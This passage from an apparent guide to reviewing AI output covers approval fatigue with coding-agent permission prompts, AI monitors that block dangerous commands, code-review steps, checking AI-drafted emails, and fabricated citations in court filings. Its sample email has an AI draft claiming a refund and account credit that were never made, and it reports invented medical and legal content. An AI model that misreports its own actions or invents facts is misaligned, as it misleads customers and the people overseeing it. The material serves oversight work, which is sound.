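Reading also becomes much less productive as errors become rare. At 30 minutes an item, 1,000 items take 500 hours. If the reviewer catches 80 errors, she spends a little over six hours of reading on each, and if she catches four, she spends 125. When mistakes are easy to undo, that is a strong argument for spending the time on tests and automated review instead. The reading can still be worth it if one escaped error, such as a wrong payment run, might cost far more than 125 hours of review. The average may mislead, because an AI system that stops making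 obvious mistakes could leave mostly the subtle or expensive ones.

### Asking permission for every action

An agent can ask for approval dozens of times before it finishes a piece of work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. The company's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

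The approval rate alone can't show that people have stopped reading. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of all commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they do not approve everything. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and a user might reject one only because they want the work done differently.

To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which another AI system checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed, so both checks together would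 have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with repetition wearing down attention, but 17% was already low, so repetition within the session explains only part of the failure. Some of the drop may also have occurred because hasty testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would lower the later figure.

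Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify a new default setting. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Developers might look harder if their own customer database were at risk. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and its earlier post warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review there.

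By June 2026, nearly half of the users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore find that employees approve prompts they have barely read, or turn the prompts off.

### Supervising work you no longer do

According to Bodkin and colleagues, Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the people overseeing it lose their mental skills. Automation takes over the routine work that gave people practice, and leaves them to supervise it and deal with its failures. As the automation improves, people get less practice, while the problems left for them may be the ones that need the most skill.

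An early sign from colonoscopy is that people may get worse at spotting problems themselves once they routinely use AI. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, before and after AI assistance became routine. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered 1,443 procedures, but it compared only the three months before with the three months after and did not assign AI at random, so the drop may have other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients. The study also cannot show whether the drop lasts.

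Evidence closer to code review comes from developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which using AI impaired developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, all skills a reviewer needs, and on average did not make them significantly faster. Unlike the endoscopists, who may have lost an ability they once had, these developers did not fully acquire one. Failure to acquire skills matters more for a team whose junior members submit AI-made changes and review one another's, because an employer can't restore a skill they never learned.

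### Holding reviewers to account for accuracy

People check more when they expect to answer for the result. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions put more effort into verification and showed less automation bias. Because the effect depended on whether people felt accountable, putting an approver's name on a record may change little if she expects nobody to ask about it.

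Extra verification takes time, which an approver with a long queue may not have. She may feel pressured to merge without it, since her manager can count merged changes this week, while an error may not be discovered for months.

Paying for accuracy has similar limits. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions, but those with the better AI system still put in less effort. Every recruiter had the same offer, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* tested rewards more directly. People found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, though a target's frequency still had a stronger effect than its reward. An employer could apply this by giving the most credit for catching the most harmful errors, instead of rewarding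 every comment equally.

### Forming a view before seeing the answer

A reviewer can also decide what a good answer looks like before opening the AI's version. Sánchez similarly recommends that doctors form their own hypotheses first, treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence and investigate any disagreement. For the late-fee change described earlier, a reviewer could first write down what a customer who pays on day nine should owe and what should happen to a half-paid invoice, then read the code and compare it with those answers.

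This proposal is untested and carries a risk. In the GPT-4 trial, the researchers suspected, but did not test, that some physicians stuck to their first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. A reviewer who has already made up her mind could similarly reject sound work.

A reviewer may need only a few minutes to write down three expected results, but producing a full report independently takes as long as doing the job without AI. For most work, it therefore makes sense to predict only the results where an error would matter most.

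### Interrupting with a question

Cognitive forcing functions are interruptions in software that make reviewers think before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that making people consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. The most effective interruptions were also the ones people tended to find frustrating or cumbersome.

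Ghosh and colleagues then tested two kinds of question with 214 people doing AI-assisted writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then judged whether the output was ready.

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing cognitive load, the mental effort the task demanded. Combining this question with the one about changing a step brought no clear advantage and may have made things worse. Participants nevertheless thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a company that chooses review prompts by asking employees which ones they like could choose the wrong ones.

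For a refund email, a question about assumptions might be "What does this reply assume about when the customer paid?" The experiment covered writing, so it is weaker evidence for code. It also doesn't show that people would keep answering thoughtfully after months of the same question, and the results with permission prompts give reason to doubt that they would.

### Making errors less rare

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to a visual search task, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. The only change that increased detection of rare targets was inserting bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, which in a review team would mean sending more sound work back to its submitters.

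*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports another failed remedy, even though people miss many targets because they never look at them.

An organisation can imitate the bursts by planting known errors, called seeded errors, in the work and telling reviewers soon afterwards which ones they missed. Planted items take time to prepare and read, and may cause extra false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen. On this evidence, a company that can afford a second reader has no clear reason to prefer planted errors.

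## Reviewing AI-written code before it is merged

Many companies tell reviewers to take extra care with AI-written code, often without specifying what that involves. An eye-tracking experiment suggests that reviewers may then spend more time on the code without reading it more closely.

### What reviewers do when a label says AI wrote the code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. The files averaged 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each. People wrote all the code, which came from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a passage with this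 label and others saw the same passage without it, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

Participants looked longer at the AI-labelled code. The label added about five seconds to the 15 they otherwise spent on one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to their time on a more complex 25-line passage. It made no meaningful difference on very short passages. The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points, because the jumps are shorter when people read line by line. The label did not change that distance, although many participants said they had read the AI-labelled code more thoroughly.

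The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many of them participants found, so the extra seconds may still have helped. Participants may have spent some of that time comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of them said they used.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether labelling code as AI-generated affects how developers review it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers checked code more and repaired it better when they knew that AI had generated it. Rahman and colleagues summarise a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human-made or AI-made. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Requiring simpler code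 may therefore help reviewers more than telling them whether a person or AI wrote it.

### The defects to expect, and the ones reviewers catch

Researchers disagree about whether AI-written code has more faults overall. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of merged agent changes had a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human changes. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced fixed bugs back to the changes that introduced them, and found slightly fewer such changes among agents' work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted Claude Code's changes 32% less often than human ones. All three papers infer faults from later repairs, so, like the revert rates discussed earlier, their figures miss faults that nobody repaired. Agents may also get easier tasks.

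*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automated checkers over code written by people and by three AI models. All three models very often wrote Python functions that accept an input and never use it. This can be harmless, or it can mean that a payment function ignores the currency. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined agents' bug fixes after they were merged and found that duplication and hard-to-follow logic were common, while outright bugs were rarer but often severe. This doesn't establish that people's fixes are cleaner.

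*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found no class of vulnerability that was more common overall in agents' changes than in human ones. Passwords and keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of agents' changes and 2.2% of human ones. The rate differed between products, at 3.3% for Claude Code and 0.5% for Codex, so reviewers should learn which flaws their own team's tool tends to introduce.

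Human reviewers mostly catch the milder problems. Bacchelli and Bird's count of review comments supports this, as does other research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). One likely reason reviewers catch these problems is that they can often judge naming or readability from the changed lines alone. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the changes they approved.

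A reviewer who follows habit will therefore probably report the duplication in an AI-written change and may miss the severe bug. This is an inference, because none of these studies planted faults in AI-written changes and counted how many the reviewers caught. The seven steps below are meant to direct more of a reviewer's time to how the code behaves.

### A payment function that looks finished

Suppose a billing company's card payments sometimes fail because the network connection drops. An employee asks an agent to make the system try again, and the agent opens a pull request with two passing tests and this function:

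```python
def charge_with_retry(provider, customer_id, amount, attempts=3):
    """Charge a customer, retrying safely after network timeouts."""
    for attempt in range(attempts):
        try:
            return provider.charge(
                customer_id, amount,
                idempotency_key=str(uuid.uuid4()),
            )
        except TimeoutError:
            if attempt == attempts - 1:
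                raise
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
```

A reviewer who skims the code sees a sensible design. The function tries three times, waits a little longer after each failure and reports an error if every attempt fails. It also sends an idempotency key, a unique code that lets the payment provider recognise a repeated request and avoid charging twice. According to the comment at the top, retrying is safe. In an experiment with 173 programmers, Li, Treude and Turel found that comments in AI-written code affected how much of it people adopted, whatever their expertise (*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, 2025).

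The function can charge a customer twice.

### 1. Refuse or split a change that is too large to read

A reviewer should first decide whether she has time to read the whole change. If not, she should send it back for the submitter to split. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) classifies more than 500 changed lines as a "large changeset" that may reduce a reviewer's focus, but this cut-off is not a measured limit on attention.

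A file is also less likely to get a comment when a pull request changes more files. In the 330,343 multi-file pull requests that Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed in *Does Order Matter?*, each additional file lowered the odds of a comment on any one file by about 8.7%. At that rate, the odds for a file in a ten-file change are about half those for a file in a two-file change. They also cite an experiment with 106 participants in which a bug in the first file was 64% more likely to be found than one in the last. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a reviewer should open the riskiest file first, wherever it appears in the list.

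Splitting a change into the smallest possible pieces may not help. In the same data, files from two- or three-file changes later needed a bug fix more than 60% of the time, compared with 35% for ten-file changes and over 59% for those with 20 or more. The measure is crude because it counts a file as faulty if the next pull request to touch it fixed a bug there, which was true of 57% of all files. Still, part of a change can be hard to judge without the rest. It is better to split by purpose, so that a reviewer sees the whole retry feature without having to read an unrelated tidy-up.

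A limit on reading speed is harder to set because some lines take much longer to understand than others. In the eye-tracking experiment, five simple lines took less time to read than six lines with nested conditions. The experiment allowed ten minutes for about 77 lines, and at that rate 500 lines would take 65 minutes. It did not test whether ten minutes was enough, but a reviewer who approves 500 lines five minutes after opening them has almost certainly not traced what the code does.

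In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners what would make them postpone or skip reviewing an AI-written change. Just over half chose a very large change that the submitter had not clearly divided, and the same share chose missing tests for changed behaviour. Only 13.4% said they now review AI-written changes last, so most do not appear to object to AI authorship itself.

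If reviewers skip this step, the record may show several comments on the first files and none on the rest, including the file where the fault later turns up.

### 2. Establish what the change is meant to do

Before opening the code, the reviewer should find the original request and write down what must be true after the change, as in the earlier late-fee example. The request might be a customer complaint, a task description or the prompt that the submitter gave the agent. The reviewer should not substitute the agent's description of the change, because it may repeat the agent's misunderstanding of the request.

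For the payment change, she might write, "We collect each invoice at most once, even if the connection fails." That sentence gives her a specific failure to look for. Without it, she might check only that the function retries, which it does.

In a test reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), one AI reviewer found all five textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one item too early. Four AI models then looked for five errors that depended on specialist knowledge, with no specification to consult. They caught between none and all of them, depending on the error and the model. The test was tiny and did not involve human reviewers, but people also need to know a rule before they can see that code breaks it.

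In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, the survey described earlier, practitioners ranked eight review activities by how much time they spend on each. Understanding a change's purpose from its description ranked lower for AI-written changes (4.01 on average) than for human-written ones (2.98). Practitioners may have good reason to distrust the description of an AI-written change, but they then need to learn its purpose from somewhere else.

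When reviewers skip this step, the code may work as written but solve the wrong problem. Someone soon opens a second pull request to undo part of the first.

### 3. Read the tests and ask what they would miss

Tests show which situations the submitter or the agent considered. In the first payment test, a fake provider times out once and then accepts the charge. In the second, it times out every time and the function stops after three attempts. In both, the fake provider fails before taking any money, so neither test covers a provider that takes the money and then loses the connection before replying.

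Both tests would still pass if someone deleted the idempotency key, so they provide no evidence that the key works. A reviewer can check any important test by breaking the code on purpose and seeing whether the test fails.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 41.0% of respondents said that tests covering the risky behaviour most often convinced them a human-written change was ready to approve, compared with 23.8% for AI-written changes. A respondent in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* complained that AI "hallucinates mock data, tests tautologies, or misses critical edge cases" while making test coverage look perfect. A tautological test passes whatever the code does.

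If AI-written code fails in production while every test still passes, that is a sign that a step was skipped before the merge. The developer who repairs the code then has to write the missing test.

### 4. Trace the paths where harm is possible

A reviewer rarely has time to trace every line, so she should start where a mistake could do serious harm. She picks a realistic case and follows it from the first input to the final effect, including through files that the change did not touch. Useful questions include:

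- **Access rights:** What happens if a user enters another customer's account number?
- **Money:** Can the same payment or refund happen twice, or in the wrong currency?
- **Deletion:** What does the code delete if the list of selected items is empty?
- **Personal data:** Does the code copy names or addresses into an error log?
- **Concurrency:** What happens if two copies of the code run at the same moment?

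For the payment function, she traces a €50 invoice when the connection drops after the provider has taken the money:

| Attempt | Key | What the provider does | What the function receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Charges €50 | No reply before the timeout |
| 2 | B | Charges €50 again, because key B is new | Confirmation of one €50 payment |

The customer has paid €100, and the company's system has recorded one successful payment. This happens because the function creates the key inside the loop, so every attempt gets a new one. If it created the key before the loop, the provider would recognise the second attempt and wouldn't charge again.

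A reviewer who also reads the code that calls this function will find another fault. If all three attempts time out, the function reports a failure even though the provider may have taken the money. A nightly job that collects unpaid invoices then calls the function again with a new key. To avoid charging the customer twice, the company should create the key when it decides to collect a payment, save it with the invoice and reuse it until it knows the outcome.

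A reviewer who read only the changed lines would miss that second fault, however carefully they read. Automated review does not remove the need to look beyond those lines. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) found that, in changes involving two to five files, AI reviewers caught 76.5% of vulnerabilities with a cause in one file but 55.1% of those with a cause spread across several.

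Practitioners say they are cautious about risky code whoever wrote it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 8.4% of practitioners were likely to accept a human-written change to login or security code without further explanation, even if it passed the automated checks, and 5.4% were likely to accept an AI-written one. The gap was much wider for changes meant to reorganise code without altering its behaviour, at 52.3% for human-written changes and 19.7% for AI-written ones. The researchers warn that the wording and order of the questions may have exaggerated these gaps. But a claim that behaviour has not changed still needs checking, and the same list of harmful paths is a good place to start.

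If nobody traces these paths, the first person to notice the fault may be a customer reading her bank statement.

### 5. Run it

Running the code shows whether the reviewer's predictions were right. She should use a copy of the system that can't affect real customers or move real money. When she tests the payment function, she has to cause the failure she traced, because an ordinary payment would succeed anyway.

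This test does so:

```python
def test_lost_reply_does_not_charge_twice():
    provider = FakeProvider(lose_first_reply=True)
    charge_with_retry(provider, "customer-42", 5000)
    assert provider.total_charged("customer-42") == 5000
```

The fake provider takes 5,000 cents and then drops the connection. Like the real one, it ignores a repeated request that carries the same key. With the agent's function, the total comes to 10,000 cents and the test fails. The test passes once the function creates the key before the loop. This test would not catch the mistake in the nightly job. Catching that requires a second test that lets all three attempts time out and then runs the job.

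*Plausible Is Not Enough* compares how eight review activities rank for human-written and AI-written changes. Running the code shifted the most, rising from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones. One practitioner in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* now routinely runs AI changes because some have passed their tests but failed on unusual cases or called functions that do not exist. If nobody runs a change, such faults may appear the first time a customer uses the feature.

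### 6. Ask the submitter to explain one non-obvious choice

The reviewer should ask the submitter about a specific decision in the code that could reasonably have been made differently. "Why does each attempt get a new key?" is a better question than "Do you understand this?", because a submitter who doesn't understand the code can still answer yes to the second.

When a reviewer asks about a possible mistake, a submitter who understands the code will either notice the mistake or give a reason that the reviewer can check. If the submitter pastes in the agent's answer instead, the reviewer has another claim to verify. One question cannot establish that the submitter understands the whole change, but it takes only a few minutes and shows whether they can answer questions about the code.

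If nobody can explain the choice, the reviewer can ask for a simpler version or try writing the difficult part herself. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 20.5% of respondents said they rewrite at least part of the difficult logic to check an AI-written change, compared with 11.1% for a human-written one. Rewriting code this way is slow, so it makes sense only for short code that could do serious harm.

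Skipping the question may cause no trouble for months. Then a developer finds an odd line, cannot learn why it is there, and either leaves it alone out of fear or removes it and breaks something else.

### 7. Approve, return or escalate

The reviewer should approve a change when she can describe what it does on each dangerous path and has evidence that it does. She should return it when the submitter can fix the problem. She should return the payment change with the failing test attached, which is more useful than the comment "possible double charge?"

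The reviewer should escalate when she doesn't know enough to judge a change, for example by asking a colleague who knows how the payment provider treats repeated requests. A 2016 study cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* found that the share of reviewers without expertise in a part of the code was strongly related to the number of defects after release. The study does not show that adding an expert would have prevented the defects, but it is a good reason not to assign risky changes based only on who is free.

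Practitioners say they are stricter with AI-written changes at this point. *Plausible Is Not Enough* asked what they would do if part of a change was probably fine but they could not verify it in time:

| Response | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
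| Block until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Blocking a change is safe, but it can leave the submitter unsure what to do next, so the reviewer should say what evidence would change her mind.

Both surveys rely on self-reports rather than observed behaviour. They also appear to draw on the same 239 respondents, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Reviewers told Khojah and colleagues that they read AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not show this. The survey respondents may also overestimate how strict they are.

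If a reviewer approves code without stating her doubts, the record looks the same as if she had none. After a failure, the team may find that she and a colleague each assumed the other had checked the payment code.

### What reading cannot reveal

Even a careful reviewer could not tell from the corrected payment function how long the provider keeps a key. If the provider deletes keys after one day and the company retries the payment after two, the customer could still pay twice. The answer may be in the provider's documentation, or the company may have to test for it.

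A reviewer also can't tell from reading the code how often the connection fails, whether the production settings match her assumptions, or how the code will handle years of untidy customer records. She may suspect that a function will be too slow with a million invoices, but she has to measure it to know. Some faults appear only when two operations happen in a particular order, which may never occur during a test.

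The review record is little help in predicting which changes will fail. *Who Finishes the Job?* compared agents' changes that later needed a fix with those that did not, and found only minor differences in the information available at merging. It concludes that teams should both read the code and monitor it after merging. Rahman, Codabux and Roy likewise found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need a later bug fix. Difficult files may attract both more comments and more bugs, so this does not mean that commenting is useless.

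The company could compare its payment provider's charges with its invoices every day and alert someone when one invoice has two charges. A customer might still pay twice, but the company could refund her before she had to complain.

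## Reviewing AI-drafted messages, reports and filings before they go out

A company that has charged a customer twice needs to write to her as well as fix its code, and an AI system may well draft the email. A reviewer can test the payment function by making the connection fail, but can't run the email to find its errors or tell from the wording alone whether a sentence is true.

### What makes text hard to check

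No single check covers an email the way one test of the payment function ran every line that the payment passed through, because each sentence in an email can be right or wrong on its own. A reviewer needs to check the date of a charge against the payment provider's records, the time a refund takes against the provider's documentation, and what the company owes the customer against its refund policy.

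Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because there is no sentence to check. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of software that turns medical consultations or dictation into clinical records. They report that AI systems invented something in 1.47% of draft-note sentences and left out relevant information from 3.45% of transcript sentences. Of the inventions, 44% were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. That works out to serious inventions in about 0.65% of note sentences and serious omissions in about 0.58% of transcript sentences. Since a transcript usually has many more sentences than the note, there may well be more serious omissions than serious inventions.

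O'Kane's team cite a direct comparison in which AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information, though more likely to invent it. But doctors choose what to leave out when they write their own notes, and may not notice that anything is missing when they approve a draft.

A fluent draft also lacks the usual signs of hurried work. AI-written notes scored higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy. One transcription tool changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes. The sentence reads well, so only someone who knew the treatment or had heard the original would notice the error.

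Human review can still make a large difference. O'Kane and colleagues report that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors may have been easier to spot than a language model's, because misheard words often make no sense in context.

### Five steps for reviewing a draft

1. Mark every factual claim, promise, number, name and citation.
2. Open the source of each one and compare.
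3. Go back to the request and ask what the recipient needs that the draft leaves out.
4. Check that the sender has the authority to make each promise.
5. Read for tone.

Tone comes last because polishing a sentence that may be cut wastes effort, and because a polished draft feels finished. The steps are practical advice, and none of the studies described below tested them as a set.

Suppose a customer writes to the billing company: "You took €50 from my card twice for my March invoice. The second payment put me overdrawn and my bank charged me €15. Please refund me. My next payment is due on Friday and I can't have this happen again." A support employee asks an AI system for a reply and gets eight sentences:

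1. Thank you for getting in touch, and I'm so sorry for the frustration this has caused.
2. I've checked your account and can see that we charged you €50 twice for invoice 4471 on 3 March.
3. This happened because of a temporary fault at your bank.
4. We have refunded €50 to your card, and it will arrive within five working days.
5. Under section 6 of our refund policy, customers who pay twice also receive one month free.
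6. I have added that credit to your account.
7. We have now fixed the problem, so it won't happen again.
8. Please reach out if there's anything else we can do to make this right!

He marks everything in sentences 2 to 7 that could be false, which comes to about a dozen items, and opens the records:

| Sentence | Source he opens | What he finds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Payment provider's record | The charges, invoice number and date are correct |
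| 3 | Engineers' fault log | The fault was in the company's own software |
| 4 | Refund record and provider's documentation | Nobody has issued a refund, and one can take ten working days |
| 5 | Refund policy | Section 6 gives a free month after a long service outage, not after a double charge |
| 6 | Customer's account | There is no credit |
| 7 | Engineers' fault log | The repair is still waiting for review |

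Five of the eight sentences are false. The error in sentence 4 is easy to miss because some AI agents can issue refunds, and the wording would be the same whether or not this one had issued one. Even sentence 2 was only partly true when the draft appeared, because "I've checked your account" refers to the employee and became true only when he opened the record.

The policy does have a section 6, and it mentions a free month. If he had only checked that the section exists, he would have promised the customer something the policy doesn't give her.

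Next he rereads her message. She mentioned a €15 bank fee and a payment due on Friday, and the draft covers neither. Reading the draft more slowly would not have revealed this. Listing what the customer asked for before opening the draft is an easy way to catch such gaps, as with the predictions suggested earlier for code.

Then he considers what he may promise. At this company, he can refund a duplicate charge himself, but only the billing manager can compensate a customer for bank fees, and he has no business guaranteeing the engineers' work. A promise may be reasonable and still not be his to make. The manager agrees to repay the fee once the customer sends proof, to turn off automatic payment on her account and to give her until the end of the month to pay the next invoice. He issues the refund, confirms that automatic payment is off, and only then rewrites the reply:

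> I'm sorry that we charged you twice for invoice 4471. The fault was in our payment system. I refunded the second €50 today, and it should reach your card within ten working days. We will also repay the €15 bank fee once you send me a statement that shows it. I have switched off automatic payments on your account, so we won't take any money on Friday. You can pay Friday's invoice by bank transfer until the end of the month, with no late fee.

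Reading for tone now takes a few seconds. He has cut "frustration", which was too weak a word for an overdrawn account, and the closing offer to do "anything else", which he could not honour.

No support team could spend this long on every email. Software can copy amounts, dates and invoice numbers from the payment record, which leaves fewer items to check by hand, and a company can write approved wording for common promises. A long report may contain several hundred marked items, and the team has only one chance to get them right. The team can divide the items up, start with those that the conclusions depend on, and have each person initial the sources they opened, so that unchecked items are easy to see.

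### Doctors and AI-drafted replies to patients

Medicine provides the best records of people reviewing AI-drafted messages in their daily work. Several American health systems have tools that draft a reply to each patient's message, and the clinician can use, edit or ignore the draft. Clinicians do not send most drafts as they are, contrary to what automation bias might suggest.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians in live pilots used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. "Using" a draft generally means starting a reply from at least part of it. In the pilot with 17.5% usage, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Usage there later rose to 35.8%, after nurses joined the physicians. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues,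 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and likewise found low use in live pilots and an almost universal need for editing.

Clinicians' low usage of AI drafts looks very different from the behavior of coding agent users, who accept permission prompts more than nine times in ten. A clinician who dislikes a draft can write her own reply, whereas refusing a coding agent's request holds up the work. But low usage doesn't prove careful review. Some clinicians may discard drafts without reading them, and the usage figures don't show how many errors remained in the replies they sent.

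Hu and colleagues describe a simulation in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Doctors wrote longer replies with GPT-4's help than they did alone, so editing did not remove all of the drafts' influence.

In another set of drafts, the most common fault was failing to address what the patient had asked. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, had two physicians assess 201 AI replies to real messages. Among replies to general messages, 56 had a fault in the information they gave. Of these, 34 did not address the patient's need for information, 21 were wrong about how the clinic works, and 11 gave inaccurate information. Some had more than one of these faults. A physician who checked only whether each statement was true could have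 approved many of the 34.

The system in that study used GPT-3.5, an old model, and could see little of the patient's record, but more recent evidence still points to omissions. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI replies with doctors' own answers using 146,000 conversations. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the AI drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Dartmouth's own account, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), says that physicians may spend more time editing such drafts than they would writing the replies themselves.

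Studies of live use have found different effects on clinicians' time. In one trial covered by Hu and colleagues, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. In another pilot, neither reading nor writing time changed, but clinicians reported less exhaustion. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes research at New York University in which using a draft saved about 20 seconds per reply. This appears to be the same research as *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. The system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

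A clinician can easily lose a saving of that size by reading drafts she doesn't use. If she uses one draft in five and saves 20 seconds on it, she loses time overall if she spends more than five seconds on each of the four she discards. The six doctors who volunteered for the pilot before Lee and colleagues' study seem to have reached a similar view. Two dropped out early, and the other four voted unanimously against adopting the tool, partly because reviewing and editing drafts added to their mental load.

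Other clinicians found the drafts useful. In one primary care pilot, they rated 74% of drafts helpful after the developers had improved the instructions to the AI, and most wanted to keep the tool. In a simulation with questions about eye disease, GPT-4 drafts edited by specialists scored higher for quality than replies written by either the specialists or the AI alone. Hu and colleagues' review reports both results. An organisation is therefore more likely to benefit if it lets staff ignore drafts freely and takes reading and editing time into account when assessing the tool. A target for the share of drafts used would push staff to send replies they would otherwise rewrite.

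### Invented citations in court filings

Courts offer a rare public record of unchecked AI text, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases that a filing cites. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, tracks court decisions that involve material an AI system made up. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software vendor. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 cases in American courts in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. These totals leave out fabrications that nobody spotted, and they cannot give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write.

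Many of these filings had no lawyer behind them. In 60% of the American cases, the people responsible were representing themselves.

Legal Reader also cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. In 53% the cited case did not exist, in 26% the case was real but the filing misdescribed it, and in 20% the filing contained a false quotation. Someone who only confirmed that each case existed could have missed nearly half of the errors. To catch them, a lawyer has to read the passage that supposedly supports the point.

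Specialist legal research tools don't remove the need to check their output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues, who found that these tools made things up at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. The library also describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

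In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. When the judge ordered him to explain himself, his explanation contained another false citation, as did a further brief he proposed while the matter was pending. He had never checked the citations himself. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he said that he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review.

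He had reviewed the brief three times without opening the cases it cited. Looking them up in a legal database would have exposed the 14 invented ones, and software can do this reliably if it searches real court records. Asking a language model to review a brief is a much weaker check, because the model can accept a citation that looks right without finding the case.

In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost without a ruling on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She based the sanctions on bad faith and repeated refusal to verify, and said that the court did not oppose using AI for legal research and writing. Few lawyers who make one mistake and correct it should expect the same outcome. But the client bore the heaviest penalty, even though only the lawyer could have been expected to do the checking.

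In *LiveVideo*, another New York case, a lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers that he "did not write, review, or authorize", in the words of Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026). One brief still contained the AI system's introduction to its own work, "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text", which anyone who had read the page would have deleted.

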